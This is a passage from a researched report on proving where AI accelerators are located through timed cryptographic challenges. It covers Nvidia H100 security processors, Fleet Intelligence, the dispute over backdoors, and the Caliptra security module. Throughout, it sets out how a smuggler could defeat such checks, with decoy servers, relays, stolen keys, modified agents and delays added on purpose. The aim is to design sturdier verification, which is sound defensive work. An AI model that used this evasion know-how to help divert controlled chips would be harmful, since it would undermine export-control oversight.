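A landmark on the public internet can't remove the variation, but it can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time. IAPS's guide suggests about 20 measurements. Suppose a chip in Tokyo answers five challenges in 9.9, 14.2, 9.2, 11.0 and 9.5 ms. The shortest time, 9.2 ms, gives a radius of 920 km, which rules out Jilin. Using the average of 10.76 ms would increase the radius to 1,076 km, which is too large to rule it out.

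Using only the fastest reply is sound here, although picking the best result would be cheating in most experiments. Queues can only make a reply slower, so one quick reply with a correct tag is enough to prove that the chip was inside the circle when it answered. Making 20 attempts, or even 20,000, doesn't help an owner in Shanghai, because no signal can travel faster than light. The outward and return journeys can take different amounts of time, since the formula uses only the total.

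Repetition helps an honest owner a lot if slow replies are independent. If each of 20 replies has a 30% chance of being quick enough, there is only a 0.08% chance that all of them will be too slow. If each has a 10% chance, that rises to 12%. But congestion can last for hours, so 20 replies within one second may all get stuck in the same queue. IAPS recommends repeating the check over hours or days before flagging a chip. Repetition doesn't help if the delay comes from a detour, because the detour delays every reply. The verifier then needs a landmark with a more direct connection.

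Measuring the actual speed of the local internet can shrink the circle further, but private fibre can defeat this approach. In the method IAPS describes, landmarks time messages to one another and draw a curve that covers about 95% of the results. Similar methods have located machines in Europe to within 100 km with 80 landmarks. Suppose signals around Osaka normally progress at only 100 km per millisecond because of detours and queues. A 9 ms reply would then suggest that the chip was within 450 km, but an owner with a straight private fibre could produce the same reply from 900 km away.

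Recording a chip's shortest time can also help detect a move. If its best time has been 9.2 ms for a year and then jumps to 10.2 ms, either the network has changed or the chip has moved. An owner could defeat this check by adding a delay from the first day and removing it when he moves the chip. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own scheme and have not worked out how to set the threshold without letting the owner interfere.

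### When a chip fails the check

Even rare errors add up over many checks. If 0.1% of honest accelerators fail each daily check, a company with 10,000 of them will have about ten false alarms a day, so automatic punishment would be a bad idea. Rajaraman and colleagues tested a rule that permanently disables a chip after one late reply, and it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips within 1,000 checks, even with low-latency 5G.

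They propose giving the chip a short licence to compute each time it passes a check, so that one late reply only pauses it until the next success. The verifier flags the chip if it misses at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip that misses one check in 1,000 would be flagged in about one in a million windows of 1,000 checks, if its misses are independent. On their simulated replies, this rule caught all 20 chips behind a 100 km relay, typically after 374 checks, but only 14 of 20 behind a 50 km relay.

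A scheme that only triggers investigations can be simpler. If the verifier waits for three failed days in a row, the company with 10,000 accelerators should have a false alarm about once in 270 years. This again assumes that failures are independent, but a damaged cable could delay every chip in a data centre for a week. The verifier should therefore compare each chip with its neighbours. If the whole site slows down together, and so do unrelated servers nearby, the network is probably the cause. If one chip stays slow while the others are fine, the verifier should examine it more closely. The owner can also slow down the whole site on purpose, so the verifier should excuse failures only for a limited time, even when a network fault is believable.

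The table shows what the Osaka landmark would see in each case.

| Cause | Tag | Time | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoy replays an old answer | Wrong | Normal | Reject it and investigate |
| A decoy uses answers that the chip prepared for correctly predicted nonces | Correct | Normal | Nothing in the data shows this, so it must protect the landmark's random number generator |
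| A decoy has a stolen key | Correct | Normal | Nothing in the data shows this either, so it needs inspections and frequent new keys |
| The owner relays the challenge to Shanghai by fibre | Correct | Never under 13.6 ms | Treat the location as unproven and investigate |
| The owner relays it by radio | Correct | Could be as low as 9.1 ms | Use a closer landmark |
| The owner switches to a faster private fibre | Correct | The shortest time drops suddenly | Calculate the radius at full fibre speed, and ask why |
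| The chip is off, in transit or behind a firewall | None | No reply | Check the registry and set a deadline |
| The network is congested | Correct | Usually slow, sometimes normal | Repeat the check and keep the shortest time |

Without a stolen key or predicted nonces, an accelerator in Shanghai could meet the 9.6 ms limit only by radio relay. The owner would need a nearly straight chain of radio links across the East China Sea, with less than 0.6 ms of equipment delay in total. Satellites would be too slow, though easier to arrange, because a round trip between Osaka and Shanghai through a satellite at 550 km takes about 12 ms. Brass and Aarne mention laser links between satellites as a possible threat. A landmark in Sendai would rule out both radio relays and satellites, because a chip in Tokyo can answer it sooner than any signal could travel to China and back.

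## What current accelerators contain and what a verifier can use

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already contain much of what a location check needs. Each has its own secret, signs reports with a key derived from that secret, and can compute HMACs. But an outside verifier can use only the signed reports, which take too long to produce for the timed exchange. The GPU uses HMACs to protect its link with the server, and a smuggler could copy the keys because the server's software also has them.

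Nvidia built these functions for confidential computing, which lets customers rent a cloud machine without the cloud company being able to read their data. The customer's programs run in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server whose memory the CPU encrypts. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

Nvidia has published only general descriptions of the design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed more of it by watching the driver, the software through which a server controls its GPU. They added monitoring code to the driver's open-source parts, intercepted calls to the closed parts, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. They couldn't watch the firmware inside the GPU, so their account of it is partly inferred.

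### Three security processors

Three small processors on the H100 do most of the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first. It checks Nvidia's signature on the GSP's firmware before launching it.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU. It takes instructions from the driver and agrees on encryption keys with it.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) is specific to confidential computing. It receives protected commands and data, wipes memory after use and, according to the patents, signs attestation reports.

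The GPU also has copy engines, which move data in and out of its memory and encrypt it with AES.

On some boards, a separate Microchip controller checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's permanent start-up code checks it too, so an owner can't bypass the check just by removing the Microchip part.

It isn't certain which processor signs the reports. According to a 2023 talk at Nvidia's developer conference, the FSP signs them, but the patents describe SEC2 as the signer. The researchers say this makes no difference to confidential computing, because customers have to trust both processors anyway. It would matter for location attestation, because a laboratory can't test how well the GPU protects its signing key, or how quickly it answers, without knowing which processor to examine.

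The answer may also change between generations. The driver's code suggests that SEC2 can start the GSP from Blackwell onwards, whereas the FSP starts it on the H100. Findings about the H100 are therefore only a rough guide to newer GPUs.

### The identity key and its certificates

Nvidia burns a Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and hashes of its firmware, then uses that key to sign reports. As in DICE, the attestation key changes whenever the firmware does, and the identity key certifies each new attestation key.

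A verifier checks a chain of five certificates. Nvidia's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the GPU model and for the "provisioner", which certifies individual GPUs. The last two certificates cover the GPU's identity key and its attestation key.

The GPU supplies only the last two certificates in the chain, and the driver supplies the other three. A dishonest owner could change the driver, so the verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate. An owner who invented a whole chain would fail the check because he can't make Nvidia's signatures. The verifier also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

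Each GPU has its own key, and a certificate links the key to a real Nvidia product, which covers much of the registration requirement. The verifier still needs a registry that records each GPU's owner and site.

How well the GPU protects its key is less clear. According to the patents, only SEC2 can read the identity key, which would keep it from the owner's software. But *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* doesn't establish several facts that would matter against a smuggler with a laboratory: whether the GPU generated the key or a factory machine injected it, whether anyone kept a copy, and whether the fuses hold it encrypted.

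### What a signed report shows

A remote verifier has to request a report through the host server:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to software on the host.
2. The software passes the nonce through the driver to the GPU.
3. The GPU puts the nonce in a report and signs it with the attestation key.
4. The host returns the report and the certificates.
5. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature, the nonce and the contents.

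The report contains 64 measurement records. Each holds a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. Nvidia publishes signed files with the correct hashes for each version, and the verifier compares these hashes with those in the report.

Nvidia offers three online services for attestation: one checks reports, one supplies the correct hashes, and one gives the status of certificates. A verifier can check reports itself, but it still needs the hashes and revocation records from Nvidia. Verifiers that use Intel's attestation service depend on Nvidia even more, because that service forwards GPU reports to Nvidia and returns no result, even for the CPU, if Nvidia's service is unavailable. An American agency could probably accept this dependence, but a foreign government checking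 American compliance with a treaty might not.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the information Nvidia's software can give a verifier after checking a report. The latest version has 31 items for each GPU, including the model, a unique identifier, the driver version, and whether secure boot and the debugging functions are on. One item shows whether the nonce in the report matches the one the GPU received. None of the items gives the GPU's location or its distance from anything. The closest item is an optional list of the GPU's connections to the switches that link GPUs together.

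A matching nonce proves that a genuine GPU signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce, but not that the GPU is in the server that returned the report. Researchers found in 2025 that Nvidia's reports weren't tied to a particular host machine, so a server could present a report from a GPU somewhere else.

Timing the report wouldn't reveal that a decoy in Tokyo had forwarded the nonce to Shanghai. The detour adds at least 18 ms at fibre speed, which would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in the attestation times that Schambach and colleagues measured.

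The reports are enough for the identity and firmware checks in the untimed set-up. But the landmark and the GPU also need a shared key that the owner doesn't know, and the reports can't provide one.

The nonce field cannot replace a proper key exchange, because the host could put its own public value there and have the GPU sign it, which would give a decoy the key.

### Why the GPU's HMAC keys don't help

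When confidential computing is on, the driver and the GSP agree on a secret using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions with them. They derive 44 keys from this secret.

| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Management commands, memory transfers and fault reports |
| SEC2 | 6 | Commands and data from the server, with three keys for encryption and three for HMAC |
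| Copy engines | 32 | Data moving in each direction, with four keys for each of eight engines |

The driver attaches HMAC tags to some of its commands, and SEC2 checks them by computing the same tags. SEC2 can therefore already do the main calculation in a timed location check.

The driver, which runs inside the customer's virtual machine, also holds all of these keys. This is sensible in confidential computing, where the aim is to protect the customer from the cloud company. But a smuggler would be running his own virtual machine, and could copy an HMAC key from its memory to a decoy in Tokyo. The decoy could then compute tags as well as the GPU can.

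SPDM itself is less of an obstacle, because a landmark could take the driver's place in the key agreement while the host only relayed the messages. The landmark and the GPU could then share a secret that the host didn't know. In Nvidia's design, however, the driver needs its SPDM session to operate the GPU, so a landmark would need a second session, which the firmware would have to support.

Nvidia's GPUs may have useful undocumented commands, but a verifier can't build a scheme on commands it doesn't know about. The IBM and Ohio State researchers read every address in the H100's 16 MB control area, about 4.2 million. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the addresses returned a nonzero value. With it on, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, because the GPU hides most of its registers from the host. Nvidia hasn't published what most of the registers do, so outsiders can't rule out a suitable function.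 The researchers asked Nvidia to explain the registers that stay visible.

Communication between the server and the GPU is probably fast enough for location attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that turning on confidential computing raised the time a B200 takes to accept a command from 3.45 µs to 15.7 µs. They attribute the increase to the encrypted path to the GSP. With eight GPUs working together, the time rose to about 31 µs, which would add about 3 km to the radius.

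31 µs is about a ninth of the 0.27 ms that the earlier example left for the host and the security module. But Asad and Grunseid timed ordinary computing commands, not attestation, and a security processor might take much longer to return a tag, especially if it was busy. They also found that Nvidia restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers in this mode to stop timing from leaking secrets. A landmark has its own clock, so the restriction wouldn't affect a location check, but it would be harder for engineers to find which part of the GPU was causing a delay.

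### What Nvidia's protections leave out

Nvidia's threat model for confidential computing assumes an attacker who may control the server's operating system, intercept traffic between the CPU and GPU, install different GPU firmware, or remove the GPU from the machine. But according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the model excludes two kinds of attack that a smuggler could use.

The first is denial of service. Whoever controls the host can stop the GPU from working or answering. A location check can tolerate this because the verifier counts a missing answer as a failure.

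The second is sophisticated physical attack, such as opening the package to probe its wiring or memory. The researchers consider such attacks difficult and likely to ruin the GPU, because modern packages have many layers and dense connections. That difficulty may be enough to protect a cloud customer, since the attacker would have to steal the data while the customer was using the machine, but it is less reassuring when the owner is the attacker.

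The threat model also assumes that the software inside the confidential virtual machine is trustworthy, but location attestation has to guard against the person who controls that software. A smuggler could therefore fake a location even if Nvidia's confidential computing worked as promised.

### When honest hardware fails

Attestation can also fail on genuine GPUs that nobody has tampered with. Nvidia describes one such case in an advisory about a memory repair for certain Hopper GPUs. A diagnostic program can blow fuses to permanently turn off a faulty part of a GPU's memory. The GPU then works normally, and the owner doesn't have to return it.

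The repair changes some hardware measurements in the attestation report. Older drivers didn't recognise the new values, so repaired GPUs failed attestation with the same kind of error that tampering could cause. Nvidia fixed the problem in a later driver and told customers that the failures weren't a security vulnerability.

Repeating the check wouldn't have helped. Suppose 2% of a company's 10,000 GPUs have had this repair. All 200 will fail the check every day until the company updates its drivers. Flagging a GPU only after it fails three days in a row works well for random network delays, but it would flag all 200 of these.

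A location verifier could avoid most of these false alarms by looking at why a report failed. The repaired GPUs could still sign the nonce with a key that Nvidia had certified, so their identity wasn't in doubt. *GPU Claims* lists the signature check separately from the comparison of measurements, so a verifier can tell which one failed. It should reject a reply with an invalid signature, but if only the measurements are wrong, it could accept the GPU's identity for now and give the owner a few weeks to update the driver. It shouldn't wait indefinitely, because a smuggler who had changed the firmware could blame the mismatch on a memory repair.

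### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tool for tracking GPUs, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Nvidia describes it mainly as a way for owners to monitor the temperature, power use and health of their GPUs. It is free, and the customer installs a small open-source program, called an agent, on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud service.

The agent also requests attestation reports from the GPUs and sends them to Nvidia for checking, and the owner sees whether each GPU passed. Nvidia's *Configuration* gives a default interval of 24 hours between checks and a minimum of five minutes. Owners can also run a check on demand, and they can turn attestation off with one setting.

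Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service attests only Blackwell GPUs and their successor, Vera Rubin. It monitors Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but doesn't attest them, although they can sign reports for confidential computing. According to the release notes in *Fleet Intelligence*, a later version added the even older A100, also without attestation. For Hopper GPUs and the A100, the service has to rely on what the host's software reports, which a dishonest owner can change. Software can also produce wrong data without tampering, as in a bug, since fixed, that the notes say gave several GB200 GPUs the same serial number.

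The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 applies to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US. Nvidia said customers could use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

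Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia's announcement didn't give a start date, list the GPUs covered, or explain what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also didn't give the total number of GPUs in use, so nobody can tell what share 100,000 represents.

The penalty for refusing to send data matters. Nvidia's *Usage* explains how to remove a server from the service with a single command, after which the agent stops sending data. Nvidia would notice the missing data but would still have to investigate. The service can also be set to remove machines automatically after they have been offline for a while. Removed machines stay in the inventory reports and in a log, and an auditor should ask to see both.

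### How does Fleet Intelligence know where a GPU is?

Nvidia hasn't fully explained how a server's location is determined, but its documentation mainly describes location as something the owner enters. Owners sort their servers into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* defines as groups of machines in similar locations, such as data centres, states or countries. Owners originally assigned zones by hand on a web page. In newer versions, according to Nvidia's *Inventory*, they pass the zone's name to the agent when they enrol a server. If they leave it out, the service lists the server as "Unassigned".

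A zone name is only the owner's claim. Someone in Shanghai can type "Tokyo".

There are signs that Nvidia also uses the timing method it was developing when TRT World reported on it in December 2025. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the current tool in similar terms. According to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*, Nvidia says more vaguely that location comes from network data and system settings, not GPS.

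The technical documents don't establish how the service determines location. The service's data has fields for the location of each machine and zone, but the release notes don't explain where the values come from. One version began recording delays between the agent and Nvidia's servers, but the notes describe this as a way to monitor performance. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows the agent collecting data from the GPU, the driver and the host, and includes no component for measuring location, though Nvidia's servers could time the delays without one. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify location for audits.

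A good location check should work even if a smuggler knows how it works, and outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia's would. Nvidia may still have good reason to keep some of the details secret, since they would be useful to a smuggler.

Even if Nvidia times the agent's replies, a quick reply would locate only the agent's host. An owner in Shanghai could run a modified agent on a cheap server in Tokyo, where it would answer Nvidia's timing messages at once. It could forward only the attestation requests to Shanghai, where a real GPU would sign them. Both checks would pass, because nothing shows that the quick reply and the signed one came from the same machine.

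Even an unmodified agent can mislead a timing check if its traffic goes through a proxy, which many companies require for security. If Nvidia timed only the network connection, it would measure the distance to the proxy. A reply from the agent itself would take at least 18 ms longer from Shanghai, but that delay could look like ordinary congestion.

Voltgrid News also reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At fibre speed, that radius requires a complete reply within 0.32 ms, which would need a landmark in the same metropolitan area and a very fast response.

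Fleet Intelligence should still make smuggling harder. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the daily signature shows that a particular GPU still exists and that somebody can run software on it. An owner who sold the GPU to a smuggler would need the buyer's cooperation to keep the signatures coming. If signatures from 500 GPUs stopped on the same day, inspectors would know where to inspect. A company can also ask Nvidia to sign its inventory report, which stops anyone from altering it undetected but doesn't verify the locations it lists.

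When Nvidia announced the service in 2025, it said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. That is consistent with a tool that runs entirely on the host, so the GPU's only role in determining its own location is to sign reports.

### Other companies' accelerators

The H100 is unusually well studied. For most other accelerators, outsiders cannot easily tell which security functions are on the die or whether a remote verifier could use them.

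AMD's data-centre GPUs contain a security processor that checks firmware at start-up. This check is a necessary part of a root of trust, but a GPU that performs it can't necessarily prove its identity to an outside verifier. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the Caliptra project, so future accelerators from any of them may include its open security module, but their current chips don't necessarily contain one.

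Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design their own accelerators, but their best-known security hardware is elsewhere in the server. Google uses separate Titan chips, Amazon uses its Nitro cards and a security chip on the server's main board, and Microsoft has designed its own security chip for new servers. As with a TPM, a verifier can use these parts to locate only the server, not the accelerator itself.

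This is less worrying than it would be for Nvidia, because the three companies run most of their accelerators in their own data centres, so fewer chips reach resellers who could relabel them and ship them elsewhere. The greater risk is remote rental, which a location check can't detect. If these companies sell more accelerators to outside customers, those buyers will have the same opportunities to divert them as Nvidia's customers do.

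US export controls don't require Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, to prove that they are outside China. But the chips' security functions would matter under an international agreement in which countries checked one another's computing. American and Chinese verifiers would then each have to trust secrets that the other country's companies had put in their chips, which neither would find easy. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its location feature, and Nvidia denies that there are any.

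For all these accelerators, a cautious verifier should treat each on-die function as unknown until the maker documents it and someone independent tests it.

### The H100, function by function

The table compares the H100 with the requirements for a location check. "Outside verifier" means a party other than Nvidia that can rely only on the owner's cooperation and Nvidia's public services.

| Function | Present in the silicon? | Can an outside verifier use it? | What remains unknown |
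|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the compute circuits | Yes, the security processors are part of the GPU | Yes, a signed report identifies the GPU | Which processor signs the report |
| Storage of the device secret | Yes, in fuses | Only through signatures made with keys that depend on it | Whether anyone has a copy, and what a laboratory attack would cost |
| Registration | Yes, each GPU has its own certified identity key | Yes, for the GPU's identity and revoked certificates, but not for its owner or site | Whether Nvidia would share its sales records |
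| Digital signatures | Yes | Yes, but only on attestation reports | How long the GPU's part of the work takes |
| Key derivation | Yes, for the attestation key and 44 session keys | No, a landmark can't request its own key | Whether new firmware could derive one and keep it from the driver |
| HMAC | Yes, SEC2 checks tags on commands | No | Whether SEC2 could return a tag, and how quickly |
| AES | Yes, in the GSP and the copy engines | No, but a location check hardly needs it | Little that matters here |
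| Random numbers | Almost certainly, because key agreement needs them | No | The quality of the noise source, and whether it resists tampering |
| Firmware checking | Yes, at start-up | Yes, through the hashes in the report | Whether the GPU refuses every old version with a known flaw |
| Fast reply to a timed challenge | The parts seem to be there | No | The shortest and typical response times |

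## Why the functions are not exposed and how they could be added

The H100 seems to contain nearly everything needed for a timed reply, yet a landmark can't request one. There are several plausible explanations, but most are only partial.

### Why a landmark can't ask

Nvidia built these functions for confidential computing. A customer who rents a GPU needs a signed report when the session starts, and then fast encryption between their own software and the GPU. They don't need a quick keyed reply, because they aren't trying to measure how far away the GPU is. This is a good explanation for why the H100 doesn't offer one, since Nvidia announced the chip in 2022, three years before Congress took up the Chip Security Act. It doesn't explain why the function is still missing, because Nvidia has already found a second use for the confidential-computing functions. Its own location service relies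 on them, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

Security engineers also dislike adding commands, because each one is another place to make a mistake. For example, the security module in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) sits beside a GPU's cache and protects private computations from a dishonest server. It has no command that authenticates a value supplied by the server. Such a command would be what cryptographers call a forgery oracle, because the server could send it false data and get back a valid tag.

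A location check can't follow that rule, because the nonce has to reach the chip through the owner's server. But the danger doesn't justify leaving the command out, because the module can restrict it to a key used for nothing else and to messages in one fixed format, which makes the tag useless for any other purpose.

Engineers outside Nvidia haven't added the function because the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so they can't even test a prototype. That restriction doesn't explain why Nvidia hasn't added it.

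Customers had little reason to ask for location checks, which make work for the buyer and mainly benefit the US government. Nvidia has also played down the diversion of controlled products. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) quotes an October statement in which the company called it insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

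On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, with chips reaching China through "our customers' customers' customer". This is a good reason to check the chip itself, which stays the same however many times it changes hands.

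China may also have discouraged Nvidia from exposing these functions. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) reports that the country's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July 2025 and told it to explain the risks and submit documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia had a lot to lose in China. It had expected to write off up to $5.5 billion because of American restrictions on the H20, a chip it sold there.

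But the summons came long after Nvidia had designed the H100, so it can't explain the original omission. Nvidia also has less to lose in China now. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites an August 2026 company statement that its revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was near zero. Buyers in other countries, though, may share the regulator's suspicions.

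The functions' original purpose and the lack of demand together seem to best explain why they are not exposed. Both obstacles are easier to overcome than a missing circuit would be, and the US government is now creating demand.

### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, says that the company's GPUs do not and should not have backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, or kill switches, which let someone else turn the system off remotely. It argues that a built-in control gives hackers a single point to attack.

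Nvidia's main example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but users distrusted it because the government could obtain the keys and listen in. Researchers also found serious flaws in it. Nvidia rejects comparisons with the features that find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional software under the user's control.

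Supporters of location checks reply that reporting a chip's location is different from disabling it. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says a timed check wouldn't reveal the chip's data, what the customer is using the chip for, or even the chip's exact location. The landmark sends a random number and gets back a tag.

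The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* says that the group opposes backdoors and kill switches too, and that the bill forbids them. This overstates the clause it quotes. The clause only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop or slow a chip outside an approved area), so a company could still choose to build one.

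The Clipper comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a stolen location key only lets the thief impersonate a chip, while Clipper's keys could be used to read private messages. Nvidia's warning about single points of attack does apply to a central server that holds the location keys of a million chips, which is another reason for each chip to agree on temporary keys with each landmark.

Nvidia has a stronger case if it is worried about what Congress will ask for next. Before introducing the Chip Security Act, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Act covers only tracking. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

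A security module that can prove its identity could probably also check a licence, so a foreign buyer can't be sure that a reporting function will only ever report. Publishing the firmware would help, because the buyer could look in the code for a command that disables the chip, then use the hash in the chip's signed report to confirm that the chip was running that code. A later update could still add such a command, but not secretly.

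Nvidia's preference for optional features is easier to satisfy, because the check doesn't require the chip to force its owner to take part. The owner controls the network and can always stop a chip from answering, so the check relies on the verifier investigating chips that don't answer. Nvidia has accepted much the same arrangement by requiring neoclouds outside the US to run Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced as optional software.

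### Adding a keyed reply in firmware

The quickest way to add the missing function would be to update the firmware of a security processor already in the GPU. On the H100, the best candidate seems to be SEC2, which already checks HMAC tags. The new firmware would have to:

- agree on a key with the landmark and keep it from the driver
- sign its half of that agreement with the attestation key, under a label that no other report uses
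- take a nonce from the driver and return a tag quickly, even when the GPU is busy
- do all this whether or not the owner has turned on confidential computing
- count the rounds and erase the key after the last one.

Adding these functions needs no new silicon if SEC2 can use an HMAC circuit, a good random number generator and some memory that the driver can't read. Nvidia hasn't published enough about SEC2 for outsiders to tell whether it can.

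James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia. Nvidia has acknowledged that it could develop a system to send "limited telemetry", including location. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do what the Act required.

But none of this shows that the GPU can quickly return a tag computed with a key that the driver can't read. Nvidia could send telemetry that includes a location without this function, as Fleet Intelligence does.

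The most important details are hard to determine from outside. SEC2 may have too little free memory for another function, or its HMAC circuit may accept only keys that the driver also holds. Requests may also have to wait behind other work. A 0.5 ms wait for a nonce would add 50 km to the radius. That wait is also nearly twice the 0.27 ms left for the host and the module in the Osaka example, so an honest chip in Tokyo would fail the check.

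Nvidia could answer most of these questions with a few days of testing. It could also publish the typical and maximum times SEC2 takes to return a tag on a busy GPU, and these figures would not help a smuggler.

According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that the work could take as little as six months and cost under $1 million, or less than $1 per GPU if spread over a million GPUs. Two industry groups, the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, were less optimistic and asked Congress in July 2025 for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before it legislated.

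The main advantage of firmware is that it can be updated on GPUs already sold. TRT World reports that Nvidia was looking for ways to extend its location service to Hopper and the older Ampere generation, which includes the A100. These generations may not all have the circuits for a keyed reply, so Nvidia would have to test each generation.

A smuggler won't install the update. If the GPU is in the registry, the verifier will see that it hasn't answered by the deadline and can investigate, but the update won't help find a GPU that nobody registered.

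### Building Caliptra into the next chip

New firmware can use only the circuits that a chip already has, but designers of the next generation can add whatever is missing. They could start from Caliptra, the open security module from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which is meant to be the same in every chip that uses it. Its intended uses include data-centre GPUs and other accelerators, and CHIPS Alliance (2025) published version 2.0 of the specification in July 2025.

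Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre on a modern process, or 0.03% of an H100's die. That share of a $30,000 accelerator's price is about $9, and the silicon itself costs much less. Xue and colleagues estimate that their module, which does more than Caliptra, would occupy 0.046% of an A100's die, although this figure comes from a model and not a finished chip.

**The device secret.** At the factory, Caliptra can generate a 512-bit seed with its own random number generator, or a machine can inject one. The fuses hold the encrypted seed. At each cold start, the hardware decrypts it, derives the identity key and erases the decrypted copy. The derived keys go into a key vault, where firmware can use them but not read them.

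The encryption adds little protection because every chip of a given design has the same decryption key. CHIPS Alliance warns that such shared keys lose all their value within a few quarters. The chip maker therefore has to shield the fuses so well that nobody can read them without destroying the chip, which a smuggler wants to avoid.

Caliptra's threat model matches a smuggler's abilities more closely than Nvidia's does, but it excludes attacks that open the package. It includes an expert with physical access who disturbs the chip's voltage or clock, or measures its power use. CHIPS Alliance assumes that an attacker in the supply chain has practically unlimited time for this.

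Caliptra has four small groups of fuses where a buyer can add secret random bits after delivery. These bits change the keys the chip uses from then on, so someone who copied the seed at the factory can't impersonate the chip unless they also learn the new bits.

In a smuggling case the buyer is the suspect, so the exporter should add the bits instead, just before shipping, and could register the resulting public key with the verifier. The exporter should fill all four groups, or the owner could change the chip's keys later and blame the failed check on a fault. This would solve much of the problem of factory copies, but the verifier would have to trust the exporter.

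**Outside review.** Anyone can inspect Caliptra's circuit design and firmware. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed version 0.9 for Microsoft in 2023 and published its findings, but version 2 has since added a great deal. CHIPS Alliance also leaves the physical layout, the defences built into it, and factory programming to each chip maker, so a good review of the open design is only weak evidence of how hard a particular accelerator is to attack.

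CHIPS Alliance says that Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. This doesn't show that the chips are already on sale, and CHIPS Alliance doesn't name any accelerator among them. Nvidia contributes to the specification but isn't listed as committed to using it. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, so a company that decided now to add Caliptra to an accelerator might start selling it in 2029.

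### What Caliptra can and can't do for a timed reply

Other processors on the chip use Caliptra through a mailbox, a small area of memory where they leave a request and collect the result. Version 2 added general cryptographic commands to this mailbox. According to CHIPS Alliance, these commands provide hashing, HMAC, key derivation, AES, random numbers, and ECDSA and ML-DSA signatures.

Caliptra can also sign a remote verifier's nonce and supply certificates that show what firmware it is running. With an accompanying log, the certificates show every version of its own firmware that has run since the last cold start. If a chip starts with version 7, which leaks keys, and the owner then updates it to version 8 without a restart, Caliptra's report would show that version 7 had run, while a report of only the current firmware would list just version 8.

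These functions cover most of the untimed set-up and the calculation of the tag, but they would still leave several gaps if an accelerator maker used them unchanged.

The first problem is that Caliptra signs data for other firmware on the chip, so a signature on a public value shows only that the accelerator's firmware requested the signature, not that the matching private value is inside Caliptra. If that firmware had a flaw, the owner might get Caliptra to sign the decoy's public value. The landmark would therefore have to check and trust the accelerator's main firmware as well as Caliptra's.

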